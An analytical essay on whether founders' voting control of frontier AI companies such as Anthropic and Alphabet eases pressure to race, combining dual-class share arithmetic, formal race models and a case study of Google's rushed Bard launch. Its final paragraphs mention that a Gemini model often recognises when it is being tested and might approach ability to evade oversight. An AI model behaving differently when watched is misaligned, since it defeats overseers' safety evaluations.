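# Whether founder control relieves the pressure on AI companies to race

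## What founder control blocks and where race pressure could come from

Founder control lets a company's founders decide shareholder votes regardless of how much of the company they own. Google's parent, Alphabet, and Facebook's owner, Meta, both have it, as do some of the younger companies developing frontier AI, the most capable models. Founders have long defended it as a way to protect long-term plans. The defence specific to AI companies is that founders whom nobody can outvote can delay a dangerous model, because shareholders can't remove them for it.

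Whether that is right depends on where race pressure comes from. Race pressure here means anything that makes a developer train or release a model sooner, or with less testing, than it would if it were alone. Founders who control the votes may have escaped most of this pressure if it comes mainly from shareholders, but they have escaped little of it if it comes from rival labs, the cost of computing power or the need to raise money again next year.

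### Votes and prices

Shareholders influence a company by trading and by voting (the vote channel). Voting works mainly through the board, because shareholders elect the directors, who appoint and dismiss the chief executive. An investor who thinks the company is moving too slowly can nominate rival directors, or support an outsider who wants to replace management and offers to buy shares directly from shareholders (a tender offer). A chief executive who fears such a campaign may speed up before one begins.

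Founder control can block pressure from shareholders. When Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it warned buyers that its founders' votes could make unwanted mergers, tender offers and the removal of directors more difficult, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*. Shareholders can still sue. In 2017 Facebook dropped a plan that its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, had approved with his majority of the votes, because shareholders had sued, according to *The Perils of Small-Minority Controllers* (Bebchuk and Kastiel, 2019). But lawsuits are slow and narrow in scope, so they are poorly suited to changing a release date.

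The price channel is the influence investors have by buying and selling shares. Suppose a company needs to raise $10 billion and its existing shares are worth $90 billion. It has to sell new shares amounting to 10% of the enlarged company. If investors have lost patience and the existing shares are worth only $40 billion, it has to sell 20% to raise the same amount. A fall in the share price also cuts the pay of staff who hold shares. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) put the combined holdings of Anthropic's 5,300 employees at an estimated $232 billion when the company listed on 19 November 2026.

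Founder control does not block pressure from the share price. Founders can win every vote at the annual meeting and still see the price halve. Their control may even add to the pressure by making shares less attractive to investors. The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO* (2026) reports that Aswath Damodaran, a New York University professor known for valuing companies, called Anthropic's voting design self-serving and wanted a "much larger discount" on its shares. If enough buyers agreed with him, founder control would make it more expensive for the company to raise capital. However, the same article reports orders for several times the number of shares on offer, so there was little sign of a shortage of buyers at the time.

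### How a founder gains and loses a majority

Founders usually keep control through super-voting shares, which carry more votes than ordinary shares, often ten each. Suppose a company has 100 shares. If the founder owns 20 shares with ten votes each and everyone else owns 80 with one vote each, the founder has 200 of the 280 votes, or 71%, with 20% of the equity. In general, a founder who owns a fraction *s* of the company in ten-vote shares has 10*s* / (1 + 9*s*) of the votes.

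That majority shrinks as the company raises money. Each funding round creates new shares, which reduces the percentage that existing holders own. This is called dilution. The table shows what happens to the same founder over five rounds that each dilute holders by 15%, assuming that the new shares carry one vote each and the founder neither buys nor sells shares.

| | Founder's stake | Founder's votes |
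|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20.0% | 71% |
| After one round | 17.0% | 67% |
| After two rounds | 14.5% | 63% |
| After three rounds | 12.3% | 58% |
| After four rounds | 10.4% | 54% |
| After five rounds | 8.9% | 49% |

A founder whose shares carry ten votes each, against one for everyone else's, loses the voting majority once their stake falls below one eleventh of the equity, about 9.1%. Lyft and Pinterest listed with twenty-vote shares, which let a founder keep a majority with a stake as low as one twenty-first, or 4.8%. A company can also sell shares with no votes, as Snap did when it listed in 2017. Its two founders then had about 36% of the equity and 89% of the votes, and further sales of non-voting shares would not have reduced their voting power.

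Early investors and staff often hold super-voting shares too, so the founder starts with a smaller percentage of the votes than the formula gives. When those holders sell, their shares commonly turn into ordinary ones, which raises the founder's percentage. A founder with 49% of the votes still has power. A speaker on the podcast The Voice of Corporate Governance said that even a holding of about 30% gives effective control in a company with a single class of shares, where votes match ownership.

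Dilution, however, links the price channel to the vote channel, because a company whose share price has fallen must sell more of itself to raise the same sum. After four rounds, the founder in the table has 10.4% of the equity and 54% of the votes. If the fifth round sells 10% of the company, the founder keeps 51% of the votes. If a lower share price means selling 20% instead, the founder keeps 48%. A founder who must keep raising money therefore has a reason to care about the share price, even if he or she only wants to protect the votes.

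Some companies close this gap by fixing the percentage of votes that founders or their families hold. Ford Motor Company's charter gives the Ford family 40% of the votes, and that percentage stayed the same while the family's stake fell from 12% in 1956 to 1.78% in early 2015. Anthropic's Class F share works the same way. The company's seven co-founders use this single share to cast 50.1% of general shareholder votes, and issuing more stock does not dilute it. The founders of such a company can sell as much of it as they like without losing voting power, but they still have to find a buyer and agree on a price.

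### Five possible sources of race pressure

The argument for founder control is about pressure from public shareholders, who see a company's results every quarter and can sell their shares within seconds. Legal experts told NPR that the commercial demands of a listing may cloud decisions that could hurt the share price, such as delaying a risky model. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, wants investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would hold after a missed revenue target. Both concerns are at least as much about pressure through the share price as about shareholder votes.

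A developer faces pressure from rival labs no matter who owns it. If it waits while the others go on, it may lose customers and its place at the frontier, and another lab will develop the dangerous capability anyway. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Can Say No?* that each company moves faster than it thinks wise because it can slow itself but not the others. Their evidence is largely public statements made in September 2026 by the heads of the labs, who have an obvious interest in the view that nobody can slow down alone. But Anthropic's prospectus also supports this account. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets it to mean that the company will not slow the pace of frontier development by itself, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to get AI systems to improve their own successors.

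Competition for researchers could also push labs to race. Few people know how to train a frontier model, and they can move between labs. A lab that looks slow may lose them, and a lab whose shares fall has less to offer them. Staff can also act together. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned five days later, after a campaign by Microsoft, venture capitalists and employees who held valuable equity, as TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* describes. This happened even though OpenAI had no public shareholders. But researchers do not always favour speed. Jan Leike, a leader of OpenAI's safety work, resigned in May 2024, complaining that safety had come second to products, and moved to Anthropic.

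Compute costs are the cost of the chips and data centres that train and run the models. Developers often sign compute commitments, contracts to pay over future years whether or not they use the capacity. Delaying a model postpones its revenue but not these payments. The Business Times contrasts Meta, which can revisit its own spending plans, with Anthropic, much of whose spending is under contract. It adds that a lender that owns no shares may still negotiate reporting duties and vetoes, which give it influence that founders' votes cannot override.

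The last possible source of race pressure is repeated private fundraising. An unlisted lab has no daily share price, but it has to keep raising money from a few large investors, who can decline to join the next round. By May 2024 Anthropic had raised $7 billion in a year, mostly from Amazon and Google, and TIME expected it to need more. Founder control does little to relieve this pressure, because the power to outvote shareholders can't make anyone invest.

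These sources of pressure reinforce one another. A rival's new model can make shareholders sell, and larger models need more compute, which means another funding round. Shareholders may therefore be passing on pressure that began elsewhere. If so, taking away their votes blocks one way that pressure reaches the founders but doesn't remove its original cause.

### The argument over insulation

Anthropic argues for insulating its co-founders in its filing. It calls them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" and warns that their decisions may conflict with the company's financial interests over the short, medium or long term, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. OpenAI's original structure had a similar purpose. Its directors owed shareholders no duty to increase profits, and Altman had helped design the structure that way. In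 company law, the scholars Zohar Goshen and Assaf Hamdani defend giving a talented founder secure control because it can make the company more valuable.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both adopted a related protection by becoming public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. Experts in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* say these companies have wide leeway to decide how to measure whether they are serving that purpose.

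Gill Whitehead is among the critics of founder control. In *The IPO wave will enshrine the AI gods' control over the future*, an essay The Economist published in May 2026, she concedes that most of the banks that failed in the global financial crisis had met the criteria for good governance on paper, and that founders have some reason to complain of short-term market pressure. But she objects that too many checks are disappearing at once. Super-voting shares, such as the ten-vote shares that secure Elon Musk's majority at SpaceX, in effect silence public investors. American states compete for large companies by offering directors stronger legal protection. Under a new Nasdaq rule, a large company can join a leading index after 15 trading days, so index funds have to buy almost at once, and active fund managers lose leverage to ask for changes. She does not accept the judgment of a few individuals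 as the last safeguard against a technology whose risks nobody yet understands well.

This argument is about accountability, and it does not show that founders who could lose a vote would release models more slowly. It bears on the race only if some shareholders want caution, and some do. New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, urged Anthropic to pause its listing until it had resolved concerns about governance, safety and the pace of development, according to Law360's *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO*. At Meta, activist shareholders tried for years to raise children's safety at annual meetings, and the company pushed back. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety. Shareholders can use their votes to demand caution as well as speed, and founder control blocks both demands.

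Bebchuk and Kastiel give a more general reason for distrust, which is that a controlling founder may own little of the company. Suppose a decision would give the founder a personal benefit worth $100 million but cost the company more than that. A founder with 10% of the equity bears a tenth of the cost, and so gains as long as the company loses less than $1 billion. With 5%, the figure is $2 billion. Bebchuk and Kastiel are concerned with empire-building and self-dealing, but the arithmetic is the same for any motive. A founder with a small stake bears little of the loss from holding back a profitable model for safety's sake, and little of the shareholders' loss from rushing out a model that goes wrong. Founder control therefore gives the founder more freedom to do either, depending on what he or she wants.

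### What each view predicts

If public shareholders drive the race, labs under founder control and labs with no public shareholders should be visibly slower or more careful than the rest. They should wait longer between finishing a model and releasing it, allow more outside testing, and sometimes hold a model back after a competitor has released a similar one. A lab should also change its behaviour when its ownership changes, for instance by hurrying more after it goes public.

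If the pressure comes from the other four sources, ownership should make little difference. Listed and unlisted labs, with and without founder control, should release models at roughly the same pace and speed up after the same events, such as a rival's launch or a large new compute contract. Pauses should happen when several labs stop together, or when an accident or a government forces a lab to stop.

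If the critics are right, insulated labs could instead move faster, because nobody inside or outside them can restrain an ambitious founder.

If the pressure to race comes mainly from shareholder votes, a listed company under founder control should already show little sign of racing. If it comes more from share prices, that company should behave much like any other listed company, and the labs that show little sign of racing should be the few that need no outside money.

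Case studies can only partly show which of these views is right, because there are few frontier labs and they differ in much besides ownership. Founders who worry about safety may seek control for that reason, so a founder-controlled lab may be careful because of its founders' views rather than their voting power. A founder who controls the votes and still races may have wanted to race anyway, in which case we would learn little about how hard shareholders push other companies. We can learn more from cases where the same people ran the same company while its rivals, funding or ownership changed.

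## What a delay costs a founder who cannot be removed

A founder who controls the company can delay an AI model without risking dismissal by shareholders. How much this relieves the pressure to race depends on what else the founder stands to lose by delaying. In several formal models of AI races, labs rush even when they have no shareholders.

### A race with no shareholders in it

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple early model, still cited in later papers, in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and some maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise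 causes a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* is the team's enmity towards rivals. A team does not care who wins if its enmity is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if its enmity is 1.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, and one of the *n* teams considers cutting its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth *s* to the team and a rival's win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so the team gains *se* each time it wins instead of a rival. But it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and loss balance at a safety level of *s* = µ/(*en*). If that number is above 1, the team chooses complete safety. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and µ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and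 the chance of disaster is 50%.

If each team knows only its own capability, the weakest teams take the most risk, because a strong team will probably win even if it takes precautions. If every team knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the runner-up. Armstrong and colleagues find that the leader can maintain a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity between teams. If the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, that level is 0.4. To overtake, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety below 0.2, so winning would be worth less than 0.2 to it. At this enmity, the runner-up values a safe win by the leader half as much as its own, so letting the leader win is worth 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2, and the runner-up has no reason to try to overtake. A smaller lead would force the leader to take fewer precautions.

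The table gives the chance of disaster that their formulas produce when µ = 1.

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More enmity always makes disaster more likely, and adding teams usually does too. Adding teams can reduce the risk only when each team knows just its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. With µ = 4 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk is about 5% with two teams and 4% with five, because in a larger field the winner is less likely to have low capability. Teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability.

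This model has no shareholders, so a team wholly owned by its founder would take the same shortcuts. Labs can therefore race without pressure from shareholders. But we can't use the model to estimate how much faster they would go with shareholders, and it assumes a single finish line with one winner.

### When rivals can hold back together

Competitors sometimes restrain themselves if they expect others to do the same. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) analyzes when this is likely. It models two companies that each either cooperate, by developing AI responsibly, or defect. A company's payoff is *a* if both cooperate, *b* if it cooperates and its rival defects, *c* if it defects and its rival cooperates, and *d* if both defect. If it thinks its rival will cooperate with probability *p*, it should cooperate when *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*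 is greater than *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

Cooperation is therefore easier when companies trust each other (high *p*), gain a lot from shared restraint (high *a*), lose little if a rival cheats (high *b*), gain little by cheating themselves (low *c*) and suffer badly if everyone cheats (low *d*). Suppose, with invented numbers, that *a* is 10, *b* is 0, *c* is 8 and *d* is 4. A company should cooperate if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will. If a fine for unsafe development lowers *c* to 6, it only needs to be more than half sure. If *c* is above 10, it should not cooperate, however sure it is.

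Askell and colleagues expect cooperation to be harder when the leading labs are close together, because a lab can then gain more by cheating. Founder control might help with trust, since a founder whom nobody can outvote can assure rivals that shareholders won't force the company to break an agreement. But shareholders also couldn't stop the founder from breaking it.

Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, and many have public shareholders, yet they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the likeliest reason is that regulation, legal liability and customers make unsafe products costly to sell. They also acknowledge that being first may matter less in AI than their analysis assumes, since latecomers can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. If so, a founder would lose less by waiting.

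### Adding owners and lenders

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a race between three labs. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out all three, and a lab that arrives earlier has better odds of winning a commercial prize. In Gan's main scenario, racing labs pass through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a rule set one pace for all three, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would be 6%.

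Gan also calculates how much danger a month of delay must remove before a lab will accept it. The measure is cumulative hazard, the monthly rate of catastrophe added up over the whole period. A racing lab requires a reduction of 8.3 percentage points, compared with 0.25 under the common rule. Competition for the prize accounts for 7.5 of those points, and another 0.5 comes from each lab counting only a third of the danger it adds. The remaining 0.25 comes from discounting, the preference for money sooner rather than later.

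The labs in Gan's model have no outside shareholders, but a higher discount rate can represent impatient investors. Doubling the rate from 3% to 6% a year raises the hurdle only from 8.3 to 9 points. This is weaker evidence than it looks that rivals matter more than investors, because the result partly reflects how Gan built the model. Gan assumed the discount rate and the speed of the race, then made the competition for the prize strong enough to explain whatever speed the discount rate didn't. Impatience alone could produce the same speed if the discount rate were about 33% a year.

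In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find that profit-seeking firms do not always race. In their model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady pace, and disaster becomes possible when the leading firm gets ahead of that research. Both firms race if the risk is low and hold back to let safety research keep up if it is high. At intermediate risk, either can happen. A lower discount rate makes restraint more likely, which gives some support to founder control if it frees founders from impatient shareholders. But both firms have the same discount rate, so the model does not cover a patient founder facing an impatient rival. Restraint is harder when firms can hide new capabilities before deploying them, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

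Owners who make the decisions themselves may still take too much risk. In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), human owners choose how much AI capacity to install. Each owner treats the economy-wide risk as fixed and invests until the cost of another unit equals the dividends expected from it. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that firms in a large enough market race to build artificial general intelligence even though they expect a net loss from achieving it.

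*The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, adds debt and circular financing, in which companies hold stakes in the AI firms that buy from them. It estimates that competition pushes investment to about 1.5 times the efficient level, or about three times where demand is less elastic. The paper is about spending rather than safety, but it describes financial pressure that founders cannot block with their votes. Gan's model and Fudenberg and Koh's have no shareholders who could dismiss a founder, so they cannot show how much the threat of dismissal adds to the race.

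### When losing the threat of removal changes the decision

A simple calculation can show when the threat matters. The formula and numbers below are an illustration and do not come from any of these papers. Suppose a founder is deciding whether to delay a finished model for more safety testing. The delay has four costs, all in the same arbitrary units and as the founder weighs them:

- *R* is the ground lost to rivals.
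- *F* is the cost of dearer funding and idle compute.
- *T* is the cost of staff who leave.
- *S* is the chance that shareholders remove the founder, multiplied by what removal would cost him or her.

The founder delays if the extra testing is worth more to the founder than *R* + *F* + *T* + *S*. Founder control sets *S* to zero and leaves the other costs unchanged. It therefore changes the decision only when the testing is worth more than *R* + *F* + *T* but less than *R* + *F* + *T* + *S*.

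| | Strong rivals | Impatient shareholders |
|---|---|---|
| Ground lost to rivals (*R*) | 30 | 5 |
| Funding and idle compute (*F*) | 10 | 2 |
| Staff who leave (*T*) | 5 | 3 |
| Threat of removal (*S*) | 5 | 40 |
| Value needed to delay without founder control | 50 | 50 |
| Value needed to delay with founder control | 45 | 10 |

Without founder control, a founder delays only if the delay is worth more than 50, whether the pressure comes from strong rivals or impatient shareholders. Founder control changes the decision if the delay is worth between 45 and 50 when rivals are strong, and between 10 and 50 when shareholders are impatient and rivals are weak. For example, a founder who values the delay at 30 would release the model on time when rivals are strong, with or without control. With impatient shareholders and weak rivals, the same founder would delay the release only if he or she had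 control.

The dispute over founder control is largely about which column better describes frontier AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, supports the column with impatient shareholders. It claims that quarterly pressure on public companies leaves little room for safety work that takes months or years. But for *S* to be 40, shareholders must be able and likely to dismiss a founder over one late model. If removal is a loss of 50 to the founder, an *S* of 40 means an 80% chance of removal, and an *S* of 5 means a 10% chance. Quarterly pressure can also work through the share price without threatening anyone's job. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) supports the column with strong rivals. It warns that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose market share to less cautious competitors.

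Strong rivals can also make a delay less valuable. In Gan's model, when one lab slows to the pace set by the common rule, the others slow only part of the way, so the industry gets only part of the safety benefit. Controlling the votes doesn't make the other labs slow further, so a founder may care a great deal about catastrophe and still think delaying alone would do little to prevent it.

### Falling share prices and founders who want to win

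The formula treats the four costs as separate, but a falling share price raises both *F* and *T* even when the founder's control is secure. Suppose impatient shareholders sell their shares instead of voting because the founder controls the company. If this raises *F* from 2 to 12 and *T* from 3 to 13, the delay must be worth more than 30 to the founder, up from 10. Founder control then changes the decision only when the delay is worth between 30 and 50, a range half as wide as the original 10 to 50.

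This effect is larger for companies that depend on outside money. BIS's *Financing the AI boom* (2026) projects that AI companies will pay for more of their investment with debt and less from their own cash flow, and describes the boom as dependent on these companies meeting high earnings expectations. Fortune (2026) reports another BIS warning that disappointing returns could cause a sudden pullback in financing.

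*S* can also be negative if shareholders are more likely to remove a founder for rushing than for waiting. Founder control then removes a reason to delay. With strong rivals and an *S* of −5, a founder who could be removed would delay for anything worth more than 40, while one who controlled the votes would delay only for something worth more than 45.

A founder may also want to win for personal reasons, such as ambition, dislike of a rival, or a belief that nobody else can be trusted with the technology. *R* is then large whatever the shareholders want, and no class of shares reduces it. The race model's term for this is enmity. When teams know nothing about anyone's capability, doubling enmity halves the safety they choose, unless they were already at or near complete safety.

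*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some evidence that people race even when they have no investors to please. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the race would last. The experiment and an accompanying model linked unsafe choices to early habits, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind, rather than to a taste for risk alone. However, playing a game is very different from running a company.

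Suppose that, in the case with impatient shareholders, the founder's wish to win raises *R* from 5 to 45. Even with secure voting control, the founder then needs the delay to be worth more than 50, the same threshold that a less competitive founder with no protection from shareholders would face.

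## Google before and after ChatGPT

Google allows a rough before-and-after comparison because its founders kept voting control while its competition changed. For years the company built chatbots without releasing them. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within four months Google had released its own chatbot to the public despite objections from some of its reviewers.

### Who controlled Google

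Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, control Alphabet through shares that carry ten votes each, an arrangement that dates from Google's 2004 stock-market listing. The table shows their holdings as reported in Alphabet's *2023 Proxy Statement* (2023), prepared for its annual shareholder meeting, and in the equivalent document from Alphabet (2026). The last row is calculated from the share counts in those documents.

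| | April 2023 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Page's votes | 26.3% | 27.4% |
| Brin's votes | 25.0% | 25.3% |
| Both founders' votes | 51.3% | 52.7% |
| Both founders' share of the voting stock | 11.1% | 11.2% |

Neither founder has a majority alone, but together they can outvote everyone else. Their combined share of the vote rose over the three years, even though Brin's holding shrank, because the number of voting shares fell. Dilution therefore did not threaten their control. PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)* is a shareholder proposal that would have the board phase out the ten-vote shares, for example within seven years. The founders can defeat any such proposal, and all ten shareholder proposals failed at the 2026 annual meeting.

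Page and Brin held this control without running the company. They stepped back in 2019, leaving Sundar Pichai as chief executive of both Google and Alphabet. The board's executive committee, which consists of Page, Brin and Pichai, exists to consider some high-level business matters. According to Alphabet, it held no meetings in 2022, though the three could have talked informally.

Google is an imperfect test of the argument for founder control, because a hired chief executive, Sundar Pichai, decided when to release its models. Outside shareholders could not remove Pichai against the founders' wishes, but the founders could, so his job depended on their support.

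### The chatbots Google kept back

In January 2020 Google's researchers announced Meena, a chatbot that could talk about almost any subject. They did not release a public demonstration, citing unsolved problems with safety and bias. Google showed a successor, LaMDA, in May 2021, but did not let the public try it until August 2022, when it began opening a restricted test app to small groups.

Employees later gave a similar explanation. *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg investigation published in Insurance Journal, reports that Google was wary of the technology's power and of the ethical problems of putting it into search. The investigation draws on internal documents and interviews with 18 current and former workers. One former employee said even Google's engineers had trouble getting access to its most advanced models.

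Google also had commercial reasons to wait. A chatbot that answers questions directly gives people less reason to click on the advertisements beside search results, and Android Authority notes that Google's own chatbot could have hurt its advertising business. Google also had a reputation to protect. At a staff meeting in December 2022, its leaders said that a mistake would harm Google more than it would harm a small company, because people rely on Google for accurate answers.

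Google was not consistently cautious before ChatGPT either. It pushed out the leaders of its ethical AI team, Timnit Gebru in December 2020 and Margaret Mitchell in February 2021, after a dispute over research on fairness. Two employees told Bloomberg that ethics reviews of products were almost entirely voluntary. Bureaucracy and the profits from search may have delayed Google as much as safety concerns did.

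Founder control may have helped Google wait, but outside shareholders had little reason to demand a chatbot before ChatGPT showed how popular one could be. Alphabet's shares lost 40% of their value in 2022, mostly before ChatGPT appeared, but investors were unhappy about other things, and the fall did not make Google release its own chatbot, LaMDA.

### The code red

Within weeks of ChatGPT's release, Google's leaders declared a "code red", and one executive told The New York Times that the company's response was make-or-break, according to Hemmadi's *Google faces chatbot challenge to search dominance* (2022). They worried that people would ask a chatbot instead of using Google Search, according to SiliconANGLE's *Report says Google is panicking over threat posed by OpenAI’s chatbot* (2022). Pichai moved teams from other projects to work on AI products.

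He also asked Page and Brin for help, according to Business Insider's *Google called on cofounders Larry Page and Sergey Brin in ChatGPT fightback* (2023). They were the two people best placed to protect a slower approach, but they helped Google move faster. They attended several meetings about speeding up its AI work, according to ETCentric's *Google Taps Page and Brin to Take on ChatGPT for AI Search*.

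These accounts all rely on reporting by The New York Times, so their agreement adds little evidence. But Bloomberg also described the code red in an investigation, and reported that it changed the company's appetite for risk. Employees told Bloomberg that Google's leaders thought the public might forgive flawed products if the company called them "experiments".

Google scored each product's readiness in areas such as child safety and fairness (its term for reducing bias). In December 2022 Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, told the group responsible for upholding Google's AI principles that it might have to compromise to speed up releases. Products would still need to score 100% in areas such as child safety, but she suggested that 80% or 85% might be enough for fairness. This is unusually direct evidence of race pressure, because it shows a company considering a lower safety standard to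 release products sooner.

OpenAI declared its own code red in December 2025, when Google's Gemini models were gaining on it, according to *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025).

### Bard and the $100 billion fall

Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023. An advertisement showed an answer from Bard that wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first pictures of planets outside the solar system. The European Southern Observatory's Very Large Telescope took them, as The Conversation points out. Reuters reported the error on 8 February, and Alphabet's shares fell that day.

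The usual figure for the loss, $100 billion, is accurate as a round number for the fall in market value that day. *A robot's $100 billion error* (Bove, 2023), published the same day, gives this figure, as does the Reuters report *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad* (Coulter and Bensinger). The Reuters report also says that the shares fell by as much as 9% during trading. But they had risen 15% since the start of the year, so even at the day's lowest price they were about 5% above where they had started the year.

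The price channel was clearly operating, but investors may have been objecting to haste, slowness or both. Coulter and Bensinger link the fall to Bard's mistake, a company event that failed to impress, and worries that Google was losing ground to Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI. Losing value over an error gives a company a reason to test more, but losing value for looking slow gives it a reason to test less. Microsoft's shares rose 3% when it announced plans to put ChatGPT into its Bing search engine and other products, which suggests that investors were rewarding speed.

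Page and Brin bore part of this loss. They owned about 11% of the voting stock, and if their stake in the whole company was similar, the fall cost them around $11 billion on paper. That gave them their own reason to want a higher share price.

The code red came about two months before the fall, so the fall cannot have caused it, although Google's leaders may already have feared how investors would react if they did nothing. After the embarrassing mistake, Google waited only until March to open Bard to the public.

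### The overruled review

Google had asked employees to test Bard before the launch. One called it "a pathological liar". Another found that its advice on landing a plane would regularly lead to a crash, and a third found that its answers about scuba diving could cause serious injury or death. In February an employee asked the company not to launch Bard, in an internal message that nearly 7,000 people viewed.

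In March, members of Gennai's team submitted a risk evaluation in which they said Bard was not ready because it could cause harm. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that she overruled the evaluation. Gennai replied that the decision was not hers alone. She said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed the analysis to senior leaders, who approved a limited experimental launch with stronger safeguards and disclaimers.

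Gennai disputes who made the decision, but not that the reviewers thought Bard was unready. Bloomberg's sources may have been unusually critical of Google, since several had left or lost influence. Other staff thought the company had done enough checks and Bard was safer than competing chatbots. Google said that responsible AI remained a top priority. The internal messages and Gennai's statement are still good evidence that Google went ahead despite serious objections from its staff.

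### What moved Google

The founders' voting power was much the same before and after ChatGPT, so it cannot explain why Google sped up. ChatGPT's arrival can explain it, because it sharply increased what Google stood to lose to rivals (*R* in the previous section's calculation). The threat that outside shareholders would remove Google's leaders (*S*) stayed close to zero.

But the pressure came from a threat to search, the source of most of Google's profits, and not simply from having a capable rival. OpenAI had been selling developers access to GPT-3, an earlier language model, since 2020, and Google had still kept LaMDA back. In late 2022, ChatGPT became popular enough to threaten the search business. Almost any owner would have wanted to defend that business, including a family that owned all of it and never intended to sell. The case therefore shows that a rival can make a founder-controlled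 company hurry, but it is weaker evidence about labs that have no such business to protect.

Microsoft, unlike Google, had no controlling founder, yet it announced its ChatGPT-based search engine in the same week that Google announced Bard. This fits the prediction that companies speed up together whatever their ownership. But this is only one pair of companies, and Microsoft was trying to gain share in the search market while Google was trying to keep it.

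Several kinds of evidence could help separate the explanations:

- Internal records from December 2022 could show whether Google's leaders talked mainly about search revenue, the share price, losing researchers or being behind in AI.
- A search company with no outside shareholders would be a good comparison. If it rushed out a chatbot just as quickly, pressure from share prices would not be needed to explain Google's haste.
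- Google's reaction to rivals in fields that earn it little money could show whether it races for technical leadership as well as to protect its profits.
- The share price could be compared with later release decisions. If investors sold after delays and Google then brought launches forward, the price channel would look more important.

None of this shows how Google would have behaved without founder control. Shareholders who could vote out its leaders might have forced the company to release LaMDA in 2021, or they might not have intervened. Finding out would require comparing Google with a similar company whose founders lost their voting majority.

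### Safety documents and staged releases

In 2025, Google sometimes released models before publishing their safety documentation. It opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public that March and published the model card, a short document describing a model's testing and limits, about three weeks later. Google explained the delay by saying the release was experimental, the same label it had used for Bard.

Google was more careful with Gemini 4 Argon, which it announced on 30 September 2026. It first gave the model only to selected cybersecurity partners. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* describes this scheme as early access for defenders such as governments and healthcare providers. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the company's chief AI architect, wrote that releasing such capabilities safely "requires a phased approach", according to BOL News' *Google restricts new Gemini AI model over misuse risks*. Google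 planned to use the partners' feedback to strengthen the model's safeguards.

The restricted period ended on 13 October, 13 days after the announcement, when Google opened the model to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). In the Gemini app, only paying subscribers could use it, RTTNews reports in *Google Begins Gemini 4 Argon Rollout With Access Limited To Paying Users* (2026). Google had taken about six weeks to launch Bard publicly after announcing it, so the length of a delay is a poor measure of how carefully a company uses the time.

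Google published much fuller documentation this time. On the day of the general release, Dragan and Popa (2026) presented Google's approach in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes testing by outside groups for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and manipulation. Google could not rule out that Argon, without its safeguards, was approaching the ability to significantly help people with major cyberattacks, provide dangerous biological information or evade human oversight.

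In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, welcomes the length of the 217-page report but criticizes some of its contents. He objects that Google compared Argon with different older models on different measures, so that Argon always came out ahead. He also notes that Argon is far more likely than its predecessors to recognize that it is being tested, which makes it harder to know whether its good behaviour would continue in ordinary use.

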